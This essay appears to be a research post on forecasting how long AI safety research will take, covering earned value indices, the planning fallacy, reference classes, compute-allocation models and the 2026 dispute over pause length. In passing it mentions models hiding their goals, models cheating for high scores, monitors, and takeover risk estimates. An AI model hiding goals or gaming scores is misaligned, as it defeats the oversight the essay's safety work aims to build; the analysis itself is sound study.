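If a project's index hardly changes after the early stages, managers can use it to predict the final cost while they still have time to act. The Project Management Institute's *The earned value body of knowledge* says this prediction is possible as early as 15% complete, citing a study of more than 400 defence programmes that later grew to over 700. According to Christensen and Heise, officials had long asserted that the index was stable, but nobody published a study supporting this until 1990.

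Their own study covered 155 US defence contracts from 44 programmes. They called an index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values between then and the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable from 20% complete on 134 contracts (86%), and from 50% complete on 153. It usually fell as the work went on, so an estimate based on it was closer to a minimum than a best guess.

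Much of this stability is arithmetical, because the index is cumulative and each new month matters less as the record gets longer. Suppose the invented company passes two packages in its next 100 weeks of work. Its index jumps from 0.5 to 400/500, or 0.8. If the same 100 weeks came after 1,600 weeks of work and eight passed packages, the index would rise only from 0.5 to 1,000/1,700, or 0.59. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index separately for each three-month period, only ten of the 155 contracts were stable even after the halfway point. A steady cumulative index is therefore weak evidence that the work is going steadily.

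Later studies disagree about how early the index settles, partly because they define stability differently. Petter and colleagues tested three definitions on 209 defence contracts from 1987 to 2012. At 20% complete, 83% were stable by Christensen and Heise's definition. Only 56% were stable if the final index had to be within 0.1 of its value at that point, and 55% if it had to be within 10% of that value. Development contracts were less stable than production contracts over the first 60% of the work, at least by the first definition.

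The index took longer to settle in smaller civilian projects. Petter and colleagues report that Henderson and Zwikael's *Does project performance stability exist?* examined 45 construction and information technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, and found that the index often did not settle until after 80% complete. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion* (2025) found that estimates of final cost for 27 defence contract efforts did not, on average, stay within 10% of the final cost until the work was about 70% complete, compared with 50% to 55% for index-based estimates in two earlier studies.

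Even an index that counts as stable may not give a precise estimate. If the invented company's index ends up within 0.1 of its present value, it will be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the programme will need between 1,667 and 2,500 weeks.

Petter and colleagues also left out the contracts that most resemble research. They removed 165 of 822 contracts because the budget had changed after an overrun, which restarts the measures. They concede that nobody can predict which contracts this will happen to. A safety programme that has to revise its plan whenever a new model behaves unexpectedly is more like those 165 contracts than the 209 they kept. So the defence studies support using a poor index as a warning, but they give little reason to trust an estimate of 2,000 weeks for a research programme.

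### Does the method suit research?

Earned value requires a list of all the work, but researchers often discover what they need to do only as they go. Modern Analyst, a trade website, describes a common case in software, where a team finishes 90% of the tasks it listed and then finds many more. Teams usually respond by re-estimating the scope. If the invented company has to add four packages because its next model is better at hiding its goals, its total budget rises to 1,400 weeks. Percent complete falls from 20% to 14%, and the estimated total rises to 2,800 weeks.

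This correction is reasonable, even though the company has lost none of its results. But it covers only the extra work the company already knows about. Revising the plan can also hide a bad record. Suppose the company raises its budget to 200 weeks per package. The two finished packages are now worth 400 weeks, so the index goes from 0.5 to 1, although nobody has done any more work. Readers of the new figure need to see the original budget beside it.

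Packages can also differ greatly in difficulty. If the two that passed took 100 weeks each because they were the easiest, and the other eight will need 300 each, the company has done 200 of 2,600 weeks' work, or 7.7%. It could give harder packages larger budgets from the start, so that they count for more. That works if somebody can predict the difficulty, perhaps from how long similar projects took, but it is much less likely to work for a problem that nobody has solved. Even accurate budgets measure effort rather than how much risk each package removes.

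Sometimes the other packages are useful only if the last one succeeds. Suppose the tenth package has to combine the other nine into a safeguard that works on a real model. After nine passes, the company would report 90%, but the risk from its models might be no lower than when it started. People may also disagree about which work depends on which. In one chip project that Ford and Sterman studied, a marketing representative and the chip's architect thought the designers could begin with few of the specifications, while the designers thought they needed most of them.

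Managers can limit the damage with a stage gate, a point where they decide whether to continue before they release more money. Team B's test could be a gate for the three packages that rely on the same training method. If a careful test gave a negative result, the company would keep the 300 weeks it had set aside for those packages.

However, the gate can make percent complete misleading. If the company cancels the three packages without replacing them, its total budget falls to 700 weeks and its percent complete rises from 20% to 29%, even though it has just learned that a large part of its plan will probably fail. The company should therefore keep the cancelled packages in the total until it shows that it no longer needs what they were meant to provide.

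Readiness levels avoid percentages. NASA rates technologies from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the technology has worked on a real mission. Team A's tool might be at level 4, because it has worked under test conditions, and Team B's monitor at level 3. These ratings are useful because they show that even the package that passed is a long way from reliable use on real models. But a tool at level 4 of 9 is not 44% complete, because the step to level 5 could take 50 weeks or 5,000.

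New models cause the most trouble for all these measures, because they can reopen finished work. Suppose Team A's tool stops working on the company's next model. The company could withdraw the credit for the package or leave it as finished and add a new one:

| Treatment | Earned value | Total budget | Percent complete | Index | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the credit | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.25 | 4,000 |
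| Add a new package | 200 | 1,100 | 18% | 0.50 | 2,200 |

Nine packages remain in both cases. The estimates differ because withdrawing the credit counts the work on the tool as a failure, and the formula then projects the same poor performance onto the remaining work. That may be fair if the original test was faulty, but adding a package describes the situation better if the tool met its criterion on the models the criterion named.

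Neither treatment helps if new models keep reopening work as fast as the company finishes it. If the company passes two packages every half-year and each new model reopens two, it will be 20% complete at the end of every half-year. The estimate at completion will keep rising, because the company will keep spending without adding to its earned value.

A contractor cannot pick a percentage if it lacks reliable information to measure its progress. If it expects to recover its costs, the IFRS Foundation requires it to record revenue only up to the costs it has incurred, and so no profit, until it can reasonably measure the outcome. The invented company could similarly report that it has spent 400 researcher-weeks and passed two packages, and give no percentage until it knows whether those two results hold for its next model.

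## Forecasting when the work will be finished

Even without a percentage, the invented company's board will want to know when the other eight packages are likely to pass. The usual method is to estimate each remaining task and add up the estimates. If Team B starts again, its monitor needs 100 researcher-weeks. The two half-done packages need 100 between them, and the five that nobody has begun need 500. The company has the equivalent of 16 full-time researchers, so the total of 700 researcher-weeks should take about 44 working weeks, or a little under a year.

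People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 49 days, still a week less than they took.

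The students took about 1.64 times as long as they predicted. If the company's researchers are equally optimistic, 44 weeks becomes 72.

When students thought aloud about a task, they mostly described how they planned to do it and seldom mentioned earlier projects. Reminding them of those projects did little to reduce the bias, which largely went away only when they had to explain how their past experience applied to the current task. The invented company could do the same with its own record. It has completed three attempts at a package, each taking 100 researcher-weeks, and two passed. If attempts keep failing at that rate and each failure means starting again, the remaining work comes to about 1,100 researcher-weeks, or 69 working weeks. Three attempts are far too few to rely on, but 69 weeks is probably a better estimate than 44.

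The students knew what a finished thesis looked like, but a list of research tasks can leave out work that nobody has thought of yet. Correcting for optimism about the listed tasks does not account for this missing work.

### Learning from past projects

Kahneman and Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, advised forecasters to start from the results of similar past projects rather than from the details of the new one. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a team he joined to write a school textbook on decision-making. Its members each guessed that they would finish in one and a half to two and a half years. When Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, although he had just given an optimistic guess himself. The team carried on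 and finished eight years later.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A forecaster picks a set of similar past projects (the reference class), finds how far they overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more.

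Railways are a good subject for this method because there are many of them and it is obvious when one is open. Safety research has no such natural class, and the choice changes the answer a great deal:

| Reference class | What happened | Invented programme's 44 weeks become |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year theses | 1.64 times the predicted time | 72 weeks |
| Products at one company that Ford and Sterman studied | 2.25 times the projected time | 98 weeks |
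| Kahneman's textbook | About four times the team's forecast | 175 weeks |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | Half still open after about 117 years | No useful date |

The last row comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked at how long a sample of mathematical conjectures had stayed open. With a half-life of 117 years, an open conjecture has a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years. Mathematicians didn't have today's AI systems for nearly all of the period studied, so the 6% figure is probably too low now.

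It makes sense to use different reference classes for different packages. A set of safety tests resembles ordinary software, and Team A's tool resembles a new product. A method for supervising systems smarter than people looks more like an open conjecture, because nobody knows whether the planned approach can work. If the programme needs every package, the least predictable one determines when the programme ends.

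Two other problems are harder to correct. Lists of past projects often leave out abandoned ones, which would have removed 40% of the cases from the textbook expert's class. The goal also stays fixed in all of these examples. Computer security may be a closer match for safety research, because defenders face new attacks as fast as they deal with old ones. But that work has never been finished, so it can't provide a finishing date either.

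### Asking people who work on the problem

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew on a whiteboard when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). Then they tried to do the same for a solution to alignment, but very few had ever thought about when that would happen. Those who gave a date expected it about 15 years later, in 2037.

A write-up of the meeting treated 2037 as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. It compared random dates from this curve with random dates from a public AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Alignment came before AGI in 58.73% of the draws. That figure is too precise, because the curve rests on a handful of guesses and a spread that the writer chose. The result also depends heavily on the AGI forecast. Using the same curve, the chance that alignment comes first would be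 24% if AGI arrived in 2030 and 79% if it arrived in 2045.

A reader objected that the calculation treats the dates of AGI and an alignment solution as independent, which they are unlikely to be. The reply was that the calculation was only an illustration. Better AI tools might bring both dates forward, and a company that took alignment seriously might delay AGI until it had a solution.

In a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how hard the alignment problem is, rather than when it will be solved. Of the respondents, 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. A funder can't use this result to estimate how long the work will take.

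A forecast can be scored only if someone can tell when the event has happened. The London write-up suggested asking a panel of 15 recognised experts how likely a proposed solution was to make very powerful AI increase human flourishing, if developers released it within five years and nobody interfered maliciously. Alignment would count as solved if their average estimate passed a threshold such as 85%. A forecasting website could run that question, but the result would depend on what the experts believe, and they might approve a solution that later fails. Forecasters also have little incentive to warn about the worst case, because there may be nobody left to score their forecasts.

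Expert opinion can also change a lot. A list of estimates published with the write-up has Paul Christiano giving a 10% chance of doom from a narrow form of misalignment with no safety work, and 5% with 20,000 people in AI safety. In late 2026, according to Christiano and Wiblin, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These estimates are for different questions, so the difference doesn't purely reflect a change of mind. But the gap of about 40 percentage points is much larger than the 5-point reduction he earlier attributed to 20,000 people working on safety.

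Narrow questions work better because they have clear answers. For example, a company could ask its researchers whether an outside team using Team A's tool will find eight of ten planted goals by June. If it asked many such questions, it would soon learn how far to trust the researchers' dates.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, proposed in *How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2014) that people who can't say even roughly how much work a problem needs can spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude. If they think it needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, for example, they would consider 1,000 to 10,000 as likely as 100,000 to 1,000,000.

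Now suppose researchers have spent 3,000 researcher-years without success, which is close to the earlier estimate for technical safety work up to 2025. That rules out everything below 3,000 and leaves the belief evenly spread between there and 1,000,000. The chance that the next doubling of effort is enough is the share of the remaining range that it covers:

ln 2 / ln(1,000,000 / 3,000) = 0.693 / 5.81 ≈ 12%.

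Each later doubling covers an equal share of the original range but takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before. The first extra researcher-years are therefore the most valuable, but even a hundred of them would have only about a 0.6% chance of succeeding.

The formula also gives a completion date if effort keeps growing at its past rate of 21% a year, which doubles total effort about every 3.6 years. Probability spread evenly over orders of magnitude of effort is then also spread evenly over time, from 2025 to about 2055, with a median around 2040. This is close to the London group's estimate, but neither figure supports the other, because the 2055 date depends entirely on choosing 1,000,000 as the upper limit.

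The limit is easy to question. The earlier estimate for rocketry, at over 3 million person-years, is outside the range altogether. Here are some other starting beliefs, all with 3,000 researcher-years already spent:

| Starting belief about the required effort | Chance that the next doubling is enough |
|---|---|
| Even up to 100,000 | 20% |
| Even up to 1,000,000 | 12% |
| Even up to 10,000,000 | 8.5% |
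| Even up to 1,000,000, with a 20% chance that no amount is enough | 9% |
| Bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred between steam engines and rocketry | 2.4% |

The bell curve is centered on about 270,000 researcher-years, with a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of ten of that. It gives a much lower chance of success than an even spread does, because early success falls in its tail. Anyone who thinks steam engines or rocketry is a fair comparison should probably prefer the bell curve.

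The model also treats alignment as a single problem that is either solved or unsolved, so it doesn't count partial results. And it counts all past effort equally, though work on the weak AI systems of 2018 may provide very little evidence about how hard it is to align a strong one. If so, the 3,000 should be smaller and the next doubling would come sooner.

### Work that has to wait for other work

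In Cotton-Barratt's model, 600 people working for five years achieve as much as 6,000 people working for six months. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and time are not interchangeable in this way. Some tasks divide neatly between workers, but others can't be divided at all. His well-known example of the second kind was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. New staff also need training from existing staff, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Doubling a group from 16 to 32 people raises the number of possible pairs from 120 to 496.

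In the invented programme, three of the packages that nobody has begun depend on the method Team B is testing. Suppose another has to combine all the results into one safeguard. With four people on each package, a package takes 25 weeks. Team B's second attempt has to come first, then the three packages that depend on it, then the combination:

25 + 25 + 25 = 75 weeks.

Dividing the work by the staff gave 44 weeks, but the packages that must be done in sequence take 75, so the work could not have finished in 44 weeks even if every estimate was right. If the company doubles its staff, the division gives 22 weeks, but the sequence still takes 75 unless larger teams can finish a single package faster.

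Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the distinction to the whole field in *A Note About Differential Technological Development* (2022). He argued that much alignment research has to happen in sequence, because researchers must understand one idea before they can look for the next. On that view, research that brings powerful AI closer leaves less time for alignment, and later hiring can't make up for the loss. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in sequence, and whether Anthropic is ready for a possible pause of ten years or more.

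Nobody has shown that such a long sequence exists. A good way to argue for one would be to list the steps and explain why each has to wait, as the company can for its three stages. For the hardest parts of alignment, researchers don't know the steps, so the sequence could be short or long.

AIs that do safety research might shorten the sequence of research steps as well as add to the workforce, since a model can think faster than a person. They can't speed up everything, because training a large model and observing how people use it take time whether humans or AIs do the research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that automated research is important because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, but that the time available still matters even if AIs do nearly all of the work.

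### A model that turns compute into safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how safety compute might reduce risk over time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

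Safety knowledge, S, grows at a rate that depends on s, the share of compute that goes to safety:

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%).

In the baseline, σ is 0.0861 per month. At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example because the company studies models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

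Knowledge reduces the hazard, λ, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

λ = (h + k × dF/dt) × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the company's best model. The h term is the risk from each month spent with models at a given level, and the k term is the risk from each step up in capability. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

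When S rises by ln 2, or 0.693, every later hazard halves. The formulas therefore give the time it takes to halve the danger from a given model:

| Safety share of compute | Learning rate, compared with a 5% share | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |

The 14.8% is the most that a constant rule can give to safety in Gan's main case, where customers may lose about 2.1 months' worth of average services during the period. The 25% is the minimum that *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests for published safety research at American companies. Five times the safety compute makes learning only 62% faster, because half of the learning doesn't depend on compute and the other half speeds up with the square root of compute.

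Gan finds that the timing of safety compute matters as well as the amount. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, so the company should devote more compute to safety near the start, relative to what customers get. If the company takes the compute from customers and makes most of the effort early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. When customers give up this much compute, slowing capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point. Halving capability research's share of compute lengthens the period by only 4.1 months, because the company's total compute keeps growing and progress depends on the square root of the amount.

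Most of the numbers that go into the model are judgements or assumptions:

| Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months at full speed, 75% risk, a rival 12 months behind | Judgements in an example by the AI Futures Project |
| Risk of 40% after a 12-month pause | A judgement by the same group about a different policy, which Gan reads as a pause |
| Research ten times as fast by the end | Assumption |
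| Half of learning needs no compute, square-root returns on the rest | Assumption |
| 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety, 45% for customers | Assumption, with partial figures from Anthropic for comparison |
| Compute doubles every six months | Illustration, similar to Anthropic's recent growth in spending |

Only the last two rows have real data beside them, and the data don't fully match the assumption. Anthropic's figures suggest that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of its compute spending, below the assumed 45%. The speed of learning depends heavily on how much of it needs compute. If all of it did, learning would be 72% faster with a safety share of 14.8% than with a share of 5%. If only a tenth did, it would be 7% faster.

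In the model, the rate at which safety knowledge accumulates depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. The company's compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so a constant 5% share gives safety eight times as much compute by the end but produces no more knowledge per month. The model also has no point at which the work is finished. Knowledge accumulates at the same rate for as long as the work continues, and a regulator decides how much risk to accept.

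A more basic limit for forecasting is that σ, the speed of safety research in Gan's model, comes from somebody's opinion about what an extra year would achieve. The opinion is that 12 more months would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Those risks correspond to H = 1.386 and H = 0.511, so knowledge has to grow by ln(1.386 / 0.511) / 12, or about 0.083 a month. Gan's figure of 0.0861 is slightly higher, presumably because waiting carries some risk too. Gan presents the results as a scenario that follows from such judgements, and they are useful for comparing policies on that basis. They can't show how much time safety research needs, because σ already assumes an answer.

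### What happened to earlier deadlines

AI companies have occasionally set dates for safety goals. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, until July 2027, to meet its goal. The company disbanded the team after ten months, but others could in principle still meet the goal. However, OpenAI never published a test for it, so it would be hard to check whether anyone had met it.

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, which he compared to an MRI scan. The two dates don't contradict each other, because the first is a company target and the second is a prediction, but a reader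 who saw only the target could easily think the science was further along.

Whether Anthropic meets the 2027 goal will depend on what counts as reliable, and on what counts as "most" problems when nobody has a full list of them. According to the essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features, which are patterns inside a model that match recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so this would be about 3% of the total at best. That percentage doesn't measure progress towards the goal, because detecting deception might require only a few of those features, or an understanding of how millions of them work together.

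Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a more systematic attempt. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026, when it rewrote its main safety policy. The roadmap sets public goals for the company's safety work, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Regular grading is better than a single date in an essay, because a missed goal should show up sooner. But Anthropic's own grade is not enough to count a result as a verified output.

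These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that a deadline for a broad safety goal will probably lapse without a clear success or failure, so forecasters can't learn much from it.

### A year or two, or many years

By late 2026 the question of how long safety research needs had become a policy dispute. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that worries people, so researchers can now experiment on it.

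Amodei would spend the time on better interpretability, alignment and testing, and on what he calls operational excellence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had already used the same figure in his interpretability essay, where he wrote that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether the "MRI" worked in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks that delay would postpone great benefits.

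Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), writing that getting the risk very small takes "many years of slowdown". He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI much smarter than people, even after allowing for what he calls the companies' nebulous plans to speed up safety research with AI. America's lead over China is nowhere near long enough for a slowdown of many years, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then a serious attempt at an international agreement. If that fails, he would resume development as slowly as the race with China allows.

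Part of the disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Gan's learning rate can illustrate this, although it comes from a judgement by Lifland's own organisation and is not evidence for either side. The figures for two and five years below extend it, ignoring any risk during the pause itself:

| Length of pause | Risk if it starts at 75% | Risk if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
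| 1 year | 40% | 10% |
| 2 years | 16% | 4% |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A year or two greatly reduces the risk in both columns, as Amodei says it could. But reducing a starting risk of 75% to below 1% takes about five years, which fits Lifland's position. Amodei and Lifland would still disagree about the starting risk, and perhaps about whether learning continues at a steady rate. If alignment depends on a long sequence of ideas, the first two years might produce many useful fixes without solving the main problem.

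Current proposals would delay AI by much less than either of them wants. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay the same milestone by about four weeks if it lasted throughout the period. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days. These estimates of delay are middle values from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. The waiting period is only one of Amodei's five proposals, and he would let an agency lengthen it substantially.

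Taking more time also adds risk if companies keep running dangerous models in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues describe the option of capping each company's risk, for example at 1% existential risk per month. A company that used its whole allowance would reach a cumulative risk of 17% after 18 months and 45% after five years. A slowdown of many years would therefore need a much stricter cap than a one-year slowdown.

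The two sides are somewhat closer on the length of an actual pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the AI Futures Project's main plan would pause development "for a couple of years". The pause is only part of the plan's longer slowdown, and it relies on cooperation between America and China, which Amodei treats as desirable but uncertain.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the argument behind the shorter estimate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Amodei asserts but does not really argue that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so the dispute is about later systems.

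Christiano thinks that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters more. He also says that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat to get high scores. He makes the length of the slowdown depend on what people have achieved instead of giving a number of years. This suits a problem of unknown difficulty, but somebody has to decide when the conditions are met.

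Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants the most dangerous systems to wait until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Neither statement includes a test, so Amodei and Lifland could watch the same two years of research and still disagree about whether it was enough.

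## How a change in productivity distorts each measure

AI tools can increase how much a week of safety research achieves, and harder problems can reduce it. Either change distorts most of the measures in the earlier sections.

Research productivity is verified output per unit of input, so by definition

verified output = input × research productivity.

The invented company passed two packages in 400 researcher-weeks, or one per 200 researcher-weeks. Suppose it then hires enough researchers to increase staff time by 50%, but productivity falls by a third. The company would pass packages at the same rate as before (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). A series of inputs, such as staff time, tracks output only while productivity is constant. Readers could correct for a steady change in productivity if they knew its rate, but finding the rate requires measuring output.

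The equation holds for any numbers because productivity is defined as output divided by input. An error in either figure therefore causes an error in measured productivity. If the company relabels an existing project as safety research without adding a verified output, its researchers will seem to have become less productive.

### Public services valued at cost

National accountants had the same problem with schools, hospitals and armies. They value most goods at their market price, but a lesson at a state school has no market price. According to the economist Richard Heys, Simon Kuznets proposed leaving such services out of the accounts, and John Hicks changed his mind at least twice. The profession settled on the convention of valuing a public service's output at the cost of its inputs.

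Under this convention, output divided by input is always one, so measured productivity cannot grow. The Office for National Statistics' *National Statistician's independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) notes that adding a profit margin to the costs would not help, because productivity would then equal the assumed margin. Patterson (2009), in *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations*, lists two more unwanted results. Extra spending always appears justified, because it raises measured output by the same amount. And a technology that cuts costs also cuts measured output, even if the public gets the same service.

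If a company measures its safety research by its budget, and AI lets it do the same research for half the money, the company will appear to be doing half as much research.

In 1993, international accounting rules recommended measuring public services directly. Britain did this for about two-thirds of its public services by value from around 1998, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023). But Heys reports that some early results were so implausible that they threatened the credibility of the national accounts. The head of the statistics office asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the methods, and *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) recommended ways to measure government output. According to Patterson, its two main principles were to treat public services as much like market goods as possible and to adjust their output for quality.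 By 2009, improvements to the methods had added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005, although the services themselves were the same as before.

Police and defence were still measured by the old convention in 2009. Of these services, defence is the most like safety research, because success often means that nothing happens. The Office for National Statistics still called measuring defence conceptually challenging in 2025, and better measures seem to depend on the defence ministry's work on "readiness", a defined state of military preparedness.

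### Research that gets harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the productivity of research in several industries. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

The growth rate measures how fast a field improves its target, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a general pay rise does not count as extra research.

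Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. Someone who knew only the number of researchers would have expected progress to speed up enormously.

Bloom and colleagues put the decline at about 7% a year, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. They model such declines with the formula

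research productivity = δ × A^(−β),

where A is the level already reached, δ is a constant, and β is how quickly research gets harder. For chips β is about 0.2, because 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so the number added per researcher rose. Economists have good reasons to prefer percentages because they want to explain economic growth. Safety research has no agreed scale, and nobody has established whether cutting a failure rate from 2% to 1% is as much progress as cutting it from 20% to 10%.

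Measured productivity also depends on which output is counted. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found the same broad pattern as Bloom and colleagues, with American firms' research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. They therefore suspect that something other than a shortage of ideas held growth back, though they accept that patents cover only some ideas. Similarly, papers per safety researcher could rise while verified results per researcher fell.

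### When AI takes over tasks

Now suppose AI starts to help the invented programme. This section assumes that each remaining package would take 200 researcher-weeks without AI, as estimated earlier. Checking takes 40% of that time, or 80 weeks, and AI does not change that. AI makes the other 60%, mostly coding and running experiments, three times as fast, which cuts it from 120 weeks to 40. A package now takes 120 researcher-weeks.

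Suppose also that a researcher-week costs $5,000. The company's spending then depends on what it pays for the computing that AI needs:

| For one package | Before AI | With cheap AI | With expensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-weeks | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Staff cost | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Computing cost | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Total spending | $1.1 million | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |
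| Computing's share of spending | 9% | 33% | 54% |

The company gets one verified package in every column. Measured by staff time, its effort has fallen by 40%. Measured by computing cost, it has tripled or grown sevenfold, and total spending could have risen or fallen. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking computing's share of research spending as a possible sign of automation. The share is a reasonable sign of automation, but it rises in both AI columns, so it doesn't show whether research has become cheaper or more expensive.

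Total staff may not fall. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because AI helps people do more while companies still need them for tasks such as setting research direction. If the invented company keeps its 16 full-time equivalents, it will still report 400 researcher-weeks every half-year but finish 3.3 packages of work instead of two.

More detailed staff records also have gaps. Time-tracking software can show researchers moving from writing code to reviewing what AI wrote, but it does not record how much mental effort the reviewing takes. Surveys about time saved can miss a task once AI does it and researchers stop thinking of it as part of their job.

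### What a GPU-hour buys

If chips get cheaper, a fixed budget buys more GPU-hours. Converting those hours into a common unit corrects for faster chips but not for better software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026. They judge the match by how well a model predicts text, and say that a fuller account would also cover what models can do and how the gains vary with scale.

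A 700-fold gain over seven years is about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.6-fold every half-year. If safety experiments improved at the same rate, the company could use 60,000 GPU-hours in each of two consecutive half-years and get 60% more from the second.

Safety research probably gains less than that, because much of it has to study the newest models rather than reproduce old ones. If the company's next model needs three times as many GPU-hours to run, 60,000 GPU-hours will be enough for only a third as many experiments on it. Measured compute could stay flat in either case.

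### The estimate after a speed-up

AI makes 60% of the programme's work three times as fast, so the overall gain is

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/3) ≈ 1.67.

This formula is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a computing job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI. The part that does not speed up limits the overall gain, so even if AI did its 60% instantly, the gain would be only a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5.

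The eight remaining packages now need 960 researcher-weeks instead of 1,600, and the whole programme needs 1,360. The cost performance index, which divides the budgeted cost of finished work by its actual cost, is slow to reflect this. Here is how it looks if the company gives credit for partly finished packages:

| Researcher-weeks spent | Packages' worth finished | Cumulative index | Total implied by the index | Total actually needed |
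|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| 600 | 3.7 | 0.61 | about 1,640 | 1,360 |
| 880 | 6 | 0.68 | about 1,470 | 1,360 |

After 600 weeks the index still overstates the total by about 280 weeks, because two-thirds of the record comes from the slow period. It is too high even after 880 weeks, when the company has finished half of the remaining packages.

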